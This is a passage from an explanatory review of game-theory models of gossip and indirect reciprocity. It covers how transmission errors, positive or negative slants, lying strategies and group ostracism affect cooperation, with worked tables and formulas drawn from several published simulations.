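The first two rows differ more than the small amount of noise would suggest. As θ approaches zero, the formula approaches 1 + *k*₀, or 2.06, rather than 1.06. Even rare errors eventually replace every observation if gossip never ends. People then agree almost perfectly about each person, but they are as likely to agree that a discriminator is bad as that a defector is good. Defectors benefit because they can refuse to help half the population without blame. Noisy gossip can therefore produce nearly as much agreement as public assessment but support less cooperation.

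### Which opinions people act on

These results depend on when payoffs are counted. In their December 2023 preprint, Kawakatsu and colleagues calculate payoffs from reputations after people have judged one another but before they gossip. The timing makes no difference when gossip is faithful, because faithful gossip doesn't change the average reputation. Murase and Hilbe use the same fact to derive the critical duration for faithful gossip. The timing does matter when gossip contains errors, because the errors change the average.

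Elsewhere in the preprint, donors act on the opinions they hold after gossip. The equations for how observers judge a discriminator use the probability that donor and observer agree about the recipient after gossip. The model therefore has the donor act on one opinion when observers judge her and on another when it calculates payoffs. In the simulations, players judge, gossip and then play, which is a more natural order. But the simulation procedure in the preprint has no transmission noise, so its agreement with the equations does not settle which opinion the donor should act on.

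It is easy to work out what changes if people act on what they have heard. Gossip moves everyone's reputation towards *m* by the same proportion, so the gap between discriminators and defectors shrinks to

(*r* − *r*_D) exp(−(μ + ν)τ).

Cooperation depends on this gap, and gossip affects it in two opposing ways. Gossip raises agreement, which widens the gap when people next judge one another, but its errors narrow the gap before anyone acts. The next table gives solutions to the preprint's equations for 100 people under Stern Judging, where nearly everyone is a discriminator, one retelling in 400 goes wrong, and the other error rates are 0.02. It shows each reputation before and after gossip, and the last two columns give the minimum benefit-to-cost ratio for each way of counting payoffs.

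| Rounds of gossip | Agreement after gossip | Discriminator's reputation | Defector's reputation | Minimum *b*/*c*, acting on opinions before gossip | Minimum *b*/*c*, acting on opinions after gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59% | 59% → 58% | 43% → 43% | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 60 | 69% | 68% → 63% | 37% → 41% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 73% | 71% → 63% | 38% → 42% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 200 | 75% | 73% → 59% | 42% → 47% | 2.3 | 5.1 |
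| 400 | 75% | 73% → 53% | 47% → 50% | 2.8 | 15 |
| Unlimited | 75% | 74% → 50% | 50% → 50% | 3.1 | None is enough |

Agreement never falls as gossip gets longer. But if people act on what they have heard, conditions for cooperation are best at about 60 rounds and then deteriorate, and after 400 rounds discriminators and defectors have almost the same reputation. The preprint's own way of counting payoffs produces a milder turning point, with the minimum ratio falling to 2.1 at around 90 to 100 rounds and then climbing to 3.1. Longer gossip makes it harder to tell good recipients from bad ones, and defectors then look better to observers even before the next period of gossip begins.

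### Can more gossip compensate for noise?

It can when the noise is light, up to a point. The table below shows how many rounds of gossip let discriminators keep out defectors at different rates of transmission error. The benefit is 5 times the cost, and everything else stays as above.

| Retellings that go wrong | Acting on opinions before gossip | Acting on opinions after gossip |
|---|---|---|
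| None | At least 12 rounds | At least 12 rounds |
| 1 in 400 | At least 13 | About 14 to 197 |
| 1 in 200 | At least 15 | About 21 to 58 |
| 1 in 100 | About 32 to 51 | No amount works |

The lower limits rise with noise in both columns, as Kawakatsu and colleagues report. If people act on the opinions they hold after gossip, there is also an upper limit, which falls much faster than the lower limit rises. With one error in 200 retellings, a population that has gossiped for 20 rounds gains by talking a little more, while one that has gossiped for 60 rounds would do better to talk less and watch more. With one error in 100 retellings, discriminators cannot keep out defectors at all unless the benefit is about 8 times the cost.

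A noisier population needs to gossip for longer to reach stability, but more gossip does not always help.

The choice of payoffs also affects other norms. With this benefit and cost, discriminators under Simple Standing can keep out defectors without any gossip. But if people act on what they have heard and one retelling in 400 goes wrong, more than about 260 rounds of gossip would let defectors in. No other norm can preserve the gap indefinitely either, because errors in gossip affect opinions in the same way whatever norm produced those opinions.

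Under Shunning, unlike the other norms in the preprint, noise reduces the amount of gossip needed to keep out defectors. Kawakatsu and colleagues explain that bad reputations perpetuate themselves under this norm, and that random errors break the cycle by introducing some good reports. When one retelling in 400 goes wrong and the benefit is 5, the equations give a requirement of about 10 rounds, compared with about 21 without noise.

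But the same errors also improve the reputations of defectors. If people act on the opinions they hold after gossip, the requirement rises to about 27 rounds. The exception therefore depends on counting the benefit discriminators get from mistaken praise but ignoring how that praise changes the way people treat defectors.

### Larger populations and shorter chains

Because the equations depend on *N* multiplied by the error rates, the same error rates do more harm in a larger population. If one retelling in 400 goes wrong, errors remove half the gap between discriminators and defectors in about 139 rounds, whatever the population size. That is twice as long as faithful copying takes to halve disagreement among 100 people, but only a fifth as long as it takes among 1,000. The larger group therefore loses most of the information long before opinions come together. At a benefit of 5, no amount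 of gossip would keep defectors out of the larger group, under either way of counting payoffs. To match the smaller group, the larger one would have to cut its errors to one retelling in 4,000.

The harm comes more from the length of the chain than from the amount of talk. Once listeners make mistakes, gossip among peers is no longer equivalent to consulting a single source, because a report from a single source is retold once rather than a hundred times. If people consulted the source with probability 0.8, which is equivalent to a hundred rounds of gossip without errors, and misheard it once in 400 times, a reputation of 0.90 would fall only to 0.898, and disagreement would still drop from 18% to about 7%. In long chains of peer gossip, the same rate of mishearing leaves the reputation at 0.74 and disagreement at 24%.

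Fresh observation also limits the damage. In the model, new judgements replace old opinions after each period of gossip, so transmission errors accumulate only between observations. A population that gossips for 400 rounds could split them into eight periods of 50, with new observations in between, so that people never act on opinions that have been retold more than 50 times. People who rarely see one another directly cannot limit errors this way.

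*Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* models gossip alongside ostracism, in which a group excludes someone. The model includes random misreporting but not malicious misreporting. The direction of an error still matters, because a group that mistakes a cooperator for a cheat may exclude someone who would have contributed. With unbiased noise, a retelling is as likely to turn a good report bad as to turn a bad report good. But when people mostly think well of one another, most errors will still damage a good name, because there are more good reports to get wrong.

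## When a positive or negative slant helps cooperation

Gossip is often slanted, because some people like to think well of others and some prefer to think the worst. Kawakatsu and colleagues find that a slant can make cooperation easier to sustain than unbiased noise does, and sometimes easier than faithful gossip does. A positive slant helps under all three norms they study. They report that a strong negative slant helps under Stern Judging, but this result depends on how observers judge defectors.

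### Measuring the slant

The transmission bias is

β = 2[ν/(μ + ν) − 1/2],

where μ is the scaled rate at which good reports turn bad and ν the rate at which bad reports turn good. At β = −1 every error harms the person under discussion, at β = +1 every error flatters him, and at β = 0 the two kinds of error are equally common. If gossip goes on long enough, the share of people who think well of anyone approaches (1 + β)/2, whatever he has done. A bias of 0.8 takes everyone's reputation towards 90%, and a bias of −0.8 takes it towards 10%.

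A slant can come from honest mistakes or from intent. Suppose Alice tells Charlie that Bob refused to help someone. Charlie may be an optimist who assumes that Bob had his reasons, or he may believe her and decide that Bob deserves another chance. Either way, he tells Dana that Bob is good. A pessimist might take an ordinary story about Bob as a warning, and someone with a grudge might hear Bob praised and report that he is bad. The model doesn't distinguish optimism from forgiveness, or pessimism from malice.

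Bias describes the direction of the errors, not their number. In a population of 100 with a total noise (μ + ν) of 3.5, a bias of +1 means that 3.5% of bad reports turn good at each retelling and no good reports turn bad. A listener who checked a single report would seldom find an error, but after 20 retellings about half of the bad reports have become good.

### The reported effects

Kawakatsu and colleagues hold the total noise fixed, vary the bias, and calculate how long people must gossip before discriminators can resist other strategies. They use total noise levels of 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5, with a benefit of 5, a cost of 1, and rates of 0.02 for both failed actions and assessment errors. With the same benefit, cost and error rates but no transmission noise, the critical gossip duration is 0.118, or about 12 rounds among 100 people.

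Under Stern Judging with a total noise of 0.5, the population needs less gossip as the bias becomes more positive. At total noise levels of 2.0 and 3.5, positive bias still reduces the amount of gossip needed, but a slight negative bias raises it and a strong one lowers it again.

A slight negative bias can do harm because it brings opinion closer to an even split, where disagreement is greatest. Among 100 people with a total noise of 2.0 and no bias, about 54% of opinions are good after 18 rounds. A bias of −0.2 lowers this to about 51%, and a bias of −1 lowers it to about 40%. At 40%, opinion is far enough below an even split that people begin to agree again, because most opinions are now bad.

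Under Simple Standing and Shunning, negative bias only harms cooperation. Kawakatsu and colleagues attribute the difference from Stern Judging to how the norms treat a donor who meets a bad person. Stern Judging distinguishes justified from unjustified conduct toward that person, while Simple Standing excuses any conduct and Shunning condemns it all. Under those two norms, observers therefore learn less from donors' conduct as bad reputations become more common.

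### Why a strong slant produces agreement

The explanation Kawakatsu and colleagues offer is that people reach agreement sooner when nearly all errors point the same way. The formula for long-run disagreement supports this. In terms of β and the total noise θ, it becomes

(1 − β²) × θ/(1 + 2θ).

Because the bias enters only as a square, praise and blame are equally good at producing agreement.

| Bias β | Long-run share of good opinions | Disagreement, noise 0.5 | Disagreement, noise 2.0 | Disagreement, noise 3.5 |
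|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.8 | 10% | 9% | 14% | 16% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 40% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 9% | 14% | 16% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A bias of 0.8 removes nearly two thirds of the disagreement that unbiased noise would leave, and a complete bias removes all of it. The agreement this creates doesn't reflect anyone's conduct, so if it helps cooperation, it must do so through how people judge what they see next.

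Suppose first that endless positive gossip has wrongly persuaded everyone that everyone else is good. Observers then judge donors by the same clear standard under every norm, because the norms differ only over donors who meet bad people. Helping earns a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one. With the error rates above, discriminators have a reputation of 96% after fresh observation, and a lone defector has one of 2%. This holds even under Shunning, where endless faithful gossip would leave discriminators at 34%.

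Now suppose that everyone thinks everyone else is bad. People agree as completely as they did after universal praise, but under Stern Judging the correct thing to do is now to refuse help. Discriminators and defectors therefore both refuse everyone. If observers judge a defector by the same opinions, 98% of them approve of him, the same share as approve of a discriminator. He never gives up anything to help others, so discriminators have no advantage that would keep him out.

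### Testing the negative slant

Whether strong negative bias helps therefore depends on which opinions observers use when they see a defector refuse to help someone. The table below gives the model's results when observers judge a defector by their opinions of recipients from before gossip, and when they use their opinions from after it. In both cases, they judge discriminators by the opinions that they and the donor hold after gossip. Each entry is the gossip duration at which discriminators can keep out defectors under Stern Judging, with payoffs calculated from the reputations people assign before the next period of gossip.

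| Total noise | Bias β | Defectors judged by opinions from before gossip | Defectors judged by opinions from after gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | At least 0.14 | 0.28 to 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | At least 0.13 | At least 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1 | At least 0.11 | At least 0.09 |
| 2.0 | −1 | At least 0.13 | No amount works |
| 2.0 | −0.2 | At least 0.19 | No amount works |
| 2.0 | 0 | At least 0.18 | 0.32 to 0.51 |
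| 2.0 | 1 | At least 0.08 | At least 0.05 |
| 3.5 | −1 | At least 0.10 | No amount works |
| 3.5 | 0 | At least 0.43 | No amount works |
| 3.5 | 1 | At least 0.06 | At least 0.04 |

Positive bias reduces the amount of gossip needed in both columns at every level of noise. Negative bias helps only in the first column, where a complete negative bias at a total noise of 3.5 lowers the requirement from 0.43 to 0.10, less than faithful gossip requires. In the second column, no amount of gossip keeps defectors out at that level of noise, and even with light noise, a negative bias doubles the requirement and adds an upper limit.

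The second assumption is easier to defend. An observer who sees a donor refuse to help doesn't know whether the donor is a discriminator or a defector, so she cannot use newer opinions for one and older opinions for the other. Computer simulations could test the result directly, because simulated observers hold only one opinion of each person at a time. But the procedure in the preprint leaves out transmission noise, so it cannot confirm that negative bias helps.

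The same reasoning explains the harm under the other two norms. Suppose total noise is 3.5, every error is negative, and observers judge everyone by what they have heard. Simple Standing needs no gossip at this benefit and cost, and more than about 20 rounds of gossip among 100 people would let defectors invade, because observers excuse any refusal to help a person they consider bad. Under Shunning, observers condemn the donor for such a refusal, and discriminators end up with reputations as poor as defectors'.

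Even if strong negative bias did protect discriminators, it would not lead people to help each other much. It appears to work best with noise of 3.5 and a bias of −1, where discriminators reach the threshold after about 10 rounds. Observers then approve of 56% of them on fresh evidence, but gossip lowers the figure to 39% before anyone plays again. After 50 rounds, 79% have a good reputation on fresh evidence, but only 14% still have it after gossip. Most observers approve of these discriminators for refusing to help people who are supposedly bad. If people act on what they have heard, they refuse to help in about six out of seven encounters.

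So a strategy can be stable even when the people who follow it seldom cooperate. The critical gossip duration measures whether discriminators can persist. Under faithful gossip and Stern Judging, their reputations improve as they become more stable, but with negative bias this is no longer true.

### Testing the positive slant

Positive bias passes the test in the table, but the payoffs there are based on opinions formed before gossip. If donors act on what they have heard, universal praise also protects defectors. Observers may see a defector refuse to help someone, but after the story has been passed on enough times, his reputation is good again and he can receive help without giving any.

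The next table shows an example of this under Stern Judging, with a total noise of 3.5 and a bias of +1. It gives reputations before and after gossip in a population of 99 discriminators and one defector. Observers judge everyone by the opinions they hold after gossip, and donors act on those opinions.

| Rounds of gossip | Discriminator's reputation | Defector's reputation | Discriminator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
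|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% → 62% | 39% → 49% | 2.41 | 2.39 |
| 10 | 63% → 74% | 27% → 49% | 2.90 | 2.38 |
| 20 | 85% → 92% | 9% → 55% | 3.62 | 2.69 |
| 50 | 95% → 99% | 3% → 83% | 3.88 | 4.07 |
| 100 | 96% → 100% | 2% → 97% | 3.92 | 4.76 |

Discriminators do better than the defector from about 5 rounds to about 43. Up to 43 rounds, praise mainly stops people from misreading one another's refusals, and they can still identify the defector from new observations. Beyond that, observers judge him even more accurately, but gossip changes their opinions before anyone can act on them. After 100 rounds, only 2% of people approve of him based on what they observed, but 97% would help him after gossiping.

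A positive slant is still far better than the same amount of unbiased noise. At this level of noise, no amount of unbiased gossip keeps defectors out. At a total noise of 0.5, a complete positive bias extends the upper limit from about 197 rounds to about 300. Heavy positive bias also lets discriminators hold their own after 5 rounds, compared with 12 for faithful gossip. But faithful gossip has no upper limit, so a population that gossips a great deal would do better with accurate gossip than with a positive slant.

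Unconditional cooperators also benefit from general praise. When hardly anyone looks bad, observers seldom condemn them for helping bad people, while discriminators still sometimes refuse to help a person whom an observer considers good. After 20 rounds in the example above, fresh observation gives unconditional cooperators a reputation of 89% and discriminators a reputation of 85%. That advantage outweighs the extra help they give, and unconditional cooperators can invade between about 8 and 30 rounds. They do no damage themselves, but defectors can exploit them, as they did in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues.

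### Praise for one's own group and blame for others

In all these calculations, everyone has the same slant and applies it to everyone else. But some people may be kinder or more malicious than others, and some may lie only when it benefits them. Even among people with identical habits, the slant may depend on whom they are discussing. Kawakatsu and colleagues suggest that future research study populations in which people speak well of their own group and badly of outsiders, so that β is positive for gossip about the group and negative for gossip about outsiders.

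A strong slant makes opinions uniform only if everyone slants the same way about the same person. Suppose a population is divided into two equal groups, and people gossip only within their own group for long enough that everyone comes to think all insiders are good and all outsiders are bad. Two people then agree about everyone if they belong to the same group and about no one if they don't. Agreement across the population is therefore 50%, the same as under Stern Judging with no gossip, even though every individual is completely biased.

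With more groups, agreement rises again but cooperation does not. If there are ten groups of equal size, two randomly chosen people agree about a third person 82% of the time, mostly because that person is an outsider to both and both think he is bad. Yet if everyone deals equally often with everyone else, people help in only one encounter in ten.

Under Stern Judging, new observations do not correct these opinions. If there are two groups, and Alice helps a member of her own but refuses a member of the other, her group sees two correct decisions, while the other group sees her help a bad person and refuse a good one. Barring errors, everyone in her group approves of her and everyone in the other group condemns her, so what each group observes confirms what its members were already saying.

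Whether cooperation survives inside the groups depends on how often people meet outsiders. Let *h* be the share of encounters that take place within a group, and ignore errors. A discriminator helps insiders and receives help from them, which gives her (*b* − *c*)*h*. A lone defector refuses everyone. His own group approves when he refuses outsiders, a share 1 − *h* of his encounters, and the other group approves when he refuses his fellow members, a share *h*. If donors act on these fresh judgements, he receives help in a share *h*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *h*)*h* of his encounters and earns 2*bh*(1 − *h*). Discriminators therefore do better only if

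*h* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*b*).

With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, groups can sustain cooperation among their own members once at least 60% of encounters take place within a group, although no one helps an outsider. Groups that mix evenly cannot sustain cooperation even internally, because each group rewards defectors for refusing to help people it dislikes.

This result again assumes that donors act before gossip changes their fresh judgements. If they act afterwards, members of the defector's own group have already restored his good reputation through gossip, because he is one of them. He then receives *bh*, while a discriminator earns (*b* − *c*)*h*, so the defector does better however rarely the groups meet.

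## The case that false reports destroy the value of gossip

Researchers who put truth before agreement are concerned with failures such as a group that praises all its members, which agrees about them perfectly but still protects its own defectors. Nakamaru and Kawata (2004), in *Evolution of rumours that discriminate lying defectors*, call the discrimination of defectors "the key to the evolution of cooperation". On this view, people use gossip to learn whom to avoid, so a false report can be worse than silence. Fonseca and Peters (2018) argue similarly about trade and trust that people who act on inaccurate gossip are more likely to choose untrustworthy partners, so they should rely less on gossip as it becomes less accurate.

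A short calculation gives the view a precise form. Suppose each person's impression of a donor is false with probability μ. Someone who helped then has a good reputation with probability 1 − μ, and someone who refused has one with probability μ. Helping raises the chance of receiving help later by 1 − 2μ, so it pays only if

*b*(1 − 2μ) > *c*.

*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) starts from this condition. If the cost is 1, people can be wrong about each other up to 40% of the time when the benefit is 5, and up to 25% of the time when it is 2.

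The condition doesn't depend on whether observers agree with each other. If 30% of impressions are false, a donor can expect the same return whether observers err independently or all misjudge the same 30% of donors. However, the calculation assumes that observers ignore the recipient's reputation when they judge a donor, and under Stern Judging they take it into account.

### Advisors and liars

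In Nakamaru and Kawata's simulation, the computer repeatedly drew two players at random to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. This game resembles two simultaneous donation games, one in each direction. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, two cooperators would earn 4 each, and a defector who met a cooperator would earn 5 while the cooperator lost 1.

Nakamaru and Kawata sorted 39 strategies into groups. Each strategy combined a rule for playing the game, a rule for passing on rumours and a rule for starting them. ADVISORs cooperate and start rumours about defectors. LIARs defect and tell others that they themselves are cooperative.

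LIARs could not invade a population of ADVISORs, even when the same two players seldom met more than once. A warning lets players guard against a cheat they have never met. Suppose Leo, a liar, meets 20 cooperators once each. If they learn only from experience, he cheats all of them and earns 100. If his first victim's warning reaches the other 19 in time, he earns 5.

This defence fails when players seldom receive true rumours and false ones spread quickly. Leo's claim to be cooperative then reaches most players before any warning does, so they cooperate with him and LIARs invade. Players may then agree completely that Leo is cooperative, which only helps him.

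CONDITIONAL_ADVISORs resist invasion by LIARs, but ADVISORs do not. A typical CONDITIONAL_ADVISOR passes on a rumour only if the player he heard it from has cooperated with him. LIARs never cooperate, so their boasts reach only the players they tell directly. The CONDITIONAL_ADVISOR doesn't have to work out whether a rumour is true, because he checks the speaker's conduct. Under the same conditions, LIARs did invade cooperators who relied only on their own past experience, so ignoring gossip was not a solution.

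The check works because the liars in this simulation also defect and lie about themselves. A player who cooperated in every game but slandered his rivals would pass it. In a related criticism, Számadó and colleagues argue that the cooperators' success depended on cross-checking, which requires players to interact often enough to compare rumours with experience, and that cheats did better when players interacted rarely.

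Later simulations also suggest that lies change how much gossip is useful and how far to trust it. In *A model for gossip-mediated evolution of altruism* (2016), frequent gossip favours altruism if nobody starts false rumours, but a moderate amount works best once the population includes liars. In *The evolution of cooperation when players privately evaluate others' reputations*, Fukuda and Nakamaru find that discriminators who put gossip ahead of their own experience lose to lying defectors, while some who put experience first can win.

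### When honesty itself can change

Számadó and colleagues take the argument furthest. They started from an earlier model in which enough rounds of gossip corrected occasional random mistakes, and let speakers' honesty evolve. A speaker could report every opinion truthfully, praise everyone, condemn everyone or reverse every report. At the start, 80% of each population of 100 spoke honestly, and 80% helped people with good reputations and either refused to help the rest or punished them.

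The team ran 1,700 simulations for each of four norms, with benefits from 1 to 5 times the cost. They counted cooperation as surviving if it stayed above 5% for 10,000 generations, which is a lenient test. It survived in 96 runs under Simple Standing, 89 under Shunning, 2 under a variant of Image Scoring and none under Stern Judging. Starting with 90% honest speakers and 90% cooperative players made little difference.

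Cooperation collapsed because speakers in this model neither gain nor lose by lying, so natural selection does not preserve honesty and the share of honest speakers drifts at random. Liars also do disproportionate damage because honest people repeat their lies. Once false reputations become common enough, helping others no longer benefits the helper.

Cooperation had little chance in some of these runs, such as those where the benefit of helping equals its cost, so that help creates no net gain. But it usually collapsed at higher benefits too. The result depends heavily on the assumption that speakers lose nothing by lying. Számadó and colleagues conclude that anyone who explains cooperation by reputation must also explain why speakers tell the truth. They don't claim that reputation can never sustain cooperation.

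### Groups that choose their members

In the simulations described so far, players can refuse to cooperate with a suspected cheat but cannot choose whom they meet. In *Gossip quantity and network structure can counterbalance errors in transmission*, Giardini and Vilone (2016) give groups some control over their membership. They published a revised version as *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*. A bipartite network has two kinds of nodes, here players and groups, and each link connects a player to a group.

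Members of a group play a public goods game, in which each decides whether to contribute to a common pot. A contribution costs 1 and gives every member, including the contributor, 0.85. Each player therefore loses 0.15 by contributing, whatever the others do, but four contributors earn 2.4 each and twenty earn 16 each.

Most of the simulations have 200 players, with permanent members holding half the places in each group. A group of 20 has ten permanent members who admit ten others, and a group of 4 has two who admit two others. On average, each player belongs to two groups and plays a game in each.

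Every player keeps a private score for every other player, starting at zero. The score rises by 1 when she sees him contribute and falls by 1 when she sees him refuse. Before each game, the computer picks candidates at random, and a group admits a candidate if its members' average score for him is zero or higher. Otherwise the group ostracises him.

After the game, each player speaks about 50 times and listens about 50 times. A listener combines what she hears with what she already thinks:

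new score = (own score + reported score)/2.

A game and the gossip after it make up one phase, and a generation lasts between one and five phases. The computer then picks two players at random as parents for each new player, who inherits the higher-scoring parent's strategy with probability 0.9. All scores return to zero. In a generation with only one phase, gossip comes too late to affect anyone's choices.

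The next table gives the outcomes when half the places are open. Simulations start with about half the players cooperating.

| Gossip | Groups of 4 | Groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One phase, so gossip has no effect | Cooperation dies out | Cooperation dies out |
| Two phases, no errors | Cooperators do not outcompete defectors | Cooperators outcompete defectors |
| Five phases, no errors | Cooperators outcompete defectors | Everyone cooperates |
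| Five phases, some good reports turn bad | Cooperators survive until the error rate nears 50% | Everyone cooperates in the end |

Giardini and Vilone explain the effect of gossip by saying that players who hear more about one another are better at keeping defectors out. Larger groups also let each player observe more people in every game. The advantage of larger groups probably comes partly from the payoffs as well. A defector who loses a place among four contributors gives up about as much as he saves by refusing to contribute in 16 games, while one who loses a place among twenty gives up as much as he saves in more than 100.

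Knowing who the defectors are doesn't help groups that can't keep them out. In groups of 4, cooperators disappeared when permanent members held at least three quarters of the places, even with five phases and no errors. The published version explains that at that threshold all four members are permanent and groups no longer choose anyone.

### Shutting out a cooperator and letting in a defector

An exclusion error turns a good report into a bad one. An inclusion error does the reverse, so a group may admit a defector. Suppose Alice's score for Charlie is 3 and Dana's is 1. Dana's new score is 2 if she hears Alice correctly, but −1 after an exclusion error. If Alice's score for Leo is −3 and Dana's is −1, Dana's new score is −2 after a correct report and 1 after an inclusion error.

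Inclusion errors did more damage than exclusion errors. When the error rate applied to both good and bad reports, cooperation ended even lower. Giardini and Vilone conclude that groups should reverse the legal principle of giving the accused the benefit of the doubt.

The admission rule helps explain this. Strangers have a score of zero and get in by default, so only negative reports keep defectors out. If a group wrongly rejects Charlie and another contributor takes his place, the group loses nothing, and Charlie still belongs to his permanent group. If it wrongly admits Leo instead of a contributor, every other member loses 0.85. Leo may also enter several groups because of the same mistake.

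This seems to conflict with the copying model of Kawakatsu and colleagues, in which a slant towards praise can help cooperation and a slant towards blame often harms it. But the two models use different rules for judging people. Under Stern Judging, a false accusation against Charlie also damages the reputation of anyone who helps him. In Giardini and Vilone's simulation, a player's score depends on whether he contributes, and nobody loses standing for admitting Charlie, so the accusation damages only Charlie's reputation.

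Reports also pass through fewer people than in the mutation model, where a single opinion may go through a hundred retellings before anyone observes the person it describes again. Five phases include four rounds of gossip that can affect a later choice, and a player hears about 200 reports in those rounds, or roughly one for each other player.

Reports from defectors were also useful. When only players who had no bad opinion of each other exchanged gossip, cooperation declined faster as the number of open places fell. Defectors in this simulation described others as honestly as cooperators did, so excluding them removed true warnings. A rule like that of the CONDITIONAL_ADVISORs might therefore do harm in a population where defectors cheat but don't lie.

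Giardini and Vilone conclude that transmission errors do less damage than earlier researchers thought. Their results support the case that false reports destroy the value of gossip mainly where those reports protect defectors. Because all the errors are random, the results don't show how groups would fare if defectors could arrange praise for themselves.

### Fast gossip that is often wrong

Mitchell, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *On the reliability of unreliable information*, reply that accuracy is only part of what makes information valuable. It must also be relevant, meaning that the listener needs it for a decision she faces. If Alice never meets Bob again, knowing exactly how he behaves is worth nothing to her, but even a doubtful report about a stranger she is about to meet may be quite valuable.

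The test used 150 players moving at random on a 21 by 21 grid whose opposite edges join up. Neighbours played the donation game, with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, and then gossiped. There were equal numbers of ALLC players, ALLD players and discriminators who used Stern Judging, and everyone began with a good reputation. If two partners disagreed about a third player, the one who thought well of him changed her mind, but with a set probability the listener made the opposite of the intended update.

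The team varied this error rate from 0 to 100%, along with the speed of gossip, measured as the share of the population that partners discussed at each meeting. Discriminators earned more than both other strategies only if gossip reached a minimum speed and a minimum accuracy. Above those minimums, speed could make up for errors, so a level of accuracy that was too low when partners discussed few people was good enough when they discussed many.

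A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose one player has found out that Leo is a defector. Each round, another player hears about him with probability *t*, and what she hears is wrong with probability *e*. After *i* rounds, the probability that she thinks Leo is bad is

(1 − *e*)[1 − (1 − *t*)^*i*].

The first factor is the chance that the news was right, and the second is the chance that it has reached her. The next table applies the formula to a slow, careful population and a fast, careless one.

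| Rounds since the discovery | Slow and careful: *t* = 0.1, *e* = 0.1 | Fast and careless: *t* = 0.5, *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 30% |
| 3 | 24% | 53% |
| 10 | 59% | 60% |
| 20 | 79% | 60% |

Careful gossip overtakes careless gossip after about ten rounds, but by then Leo may have cheated many people. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a cooperative society may not last long enough to benefit from the better information.

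Another experiment compared players who gossiped with players who used only their own observations, which were always correct. The error rate for gossip was 0.7, so by the formula gossipers could identify at most 30% of defectors. When players lived for up to 10,000 rounds, the observers eventually identified more defectors than the gossipers did. When players lived for up to 3,000 rounds, the gossipers did better, because observers died before they had met many other players, and newcomers kept replacing the players they knew about.

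When gossip spreads quickly, the team's equations reduce to comparing the shares of defectors that observers and gossipers know. An observer who meets *l* different people in a lifetime, in a population of *N*, knows on average a share *l*/(2*N*) of the defectors. Gossipers know a share 1 − *e*, where *e* is the share of reports that are wrong. If *l* is 120 and *N* is 150, observers identify 40% of defectors, so gossip is better if fewer than 60% of reports are wrong. In a population of 1,500, observers identify 4%, and gossip is better even if 95% of reports are wrong.

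That last figure also shows a flaw in the comparison, which counts how many defectors have a bad reputation but ignores how many cooperators have one. A population that condemned everybody would get a perfect score, although nobody in it would help anyone. The grid experiment is more convincing here because it compares payoffs, which fall when discriminators wrongly refuse to help each other.

Neither experiment lets strategies spread or die out according to their payoffs, so neither tests whether discriminators could resist invasion. Mitchell and colleagues included selection in a separate experiment, and cooperation survived even though players often didn't know the recipient's reputation, provided the benefit was high enough. But reports there were never garbled, and missing information does less harm than a false report if people give strangers the benefit of the doubt and observers approve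 of their doing so.

Three members of the team, Rauwolf, Mitchell and Bryson, had already combined selection with false reports in *Value Homophily Benefits Cooperation but Motivates Employing Incorrect Social Information* (2015). They simulated 100 players under Stern Judging for 500 generations. After each encounter, an observer announced a verdict on the donor, and a fixed share of the population received the opposite verdict. When donors and observers met at random, cooperation failed once this share reached about 20%, even with a benefit of 6 times the cost. The condition *b*(1 − 2μ) > *c* allows twice that error rate at a benefit of 5 times the cost, because it leaves out the disagreements that errors cause under Stern Judging.

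### Why the models reach different verdicts

The simulations differ in what players can do about a suspected defector and in how they find out that a report was false.

| Simulation | What players can do about a suspect | How they can correct a false report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamaru and Kawata | Defect against him | Compare it with experience, or check how the speaker has behaved | LIARs invade ADVISORs if lies spread faster than warnings |
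| Számadó and colleagues | Refuse or punish him | Observe new encounters, but never check a speaker's honesty | Cooperation nearly always collapses |
| Giardini and Vilone | Keep him out of a group | Watch him contribute or refuse in a shared game | Inclusion errors do the most harm of the two kinds |
| Mitchell and colleagues, on the grid | Refuse to help him | Observe nearby encounters | Fast gossip can make up for errors |

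Choosing partners makes a true report more valuable, because a group that keeps Leo out avoids him in every game it plays that generation. It also makes a false report in his favour more harmful, because Leo exploits one person at a time in a random pair but profits from all the contributors at once in a group of 20 that admits him.

How long a false report does harm depends on whether the people who believe it see its subject again. If an inclusion error raises Dana's score for Leo from −1 to 0.5, her group may admit him, but when she sees him refuse to contribute, her score falls to −0.5. Unless other members still think well of him, the mistake gains him only one game. In Nakamaru and Kawata's random pairs, Dana may never meet Leo again, so her bad experience with him helps only if she tells others and they hear from her before they hear from him.

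Mitchell and colleagues find gossip most useful when lives are short and populations large, since few people can then learn enough from experience. But listeners also have the fewest chances to catch a lie under those conditions. The gossipers in their model can tolerate many mistakes because the mistakes are random and true warnings keep arriving. If defectors could spread praise of themselves just as fast, that speed would help them too, as it helped the LIARs.

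## Why people lie about others, and how listeners can protect themselves

Most of the models described so far assume a fixed rate of false reports, regardless of what people stand to gain from them. The third view of distorted gossip treats lying as a strategy, which spreads if it benefits the liar more than honesty would and dies out if it benefits the liar less. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, contrast this approach with treating "dishonesty as noise". People who see liars prosper may copy them, so a population that can cope with a few false reports today may face many more later.

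In an earlier model by Számadó and colleagues, lying could evolve, but speakers neither gained nor lost by it. Wu and colleagues work out when a speaker gains by lying.

### What a speaker gains from a lie

Their calculation depends on fitness interdependence, the extent to which one individual's success in surviving and reproducing affects another's, which is measured by a number called the stake. If Alice's stake in Bob is 0.5, every unit he gains is worth half a unit to her, and she will give up *c* units to give him *b* units whenever 0.5*b* > *c*. Stakes are positive between people who depend on each other, negative between rivals and zero between people who don't affect each other. Wu and colleagues suggest that because people can't measure a stake directly, they infer it from cues such as shared group membership, past help, and expressions of anger or gratitude.

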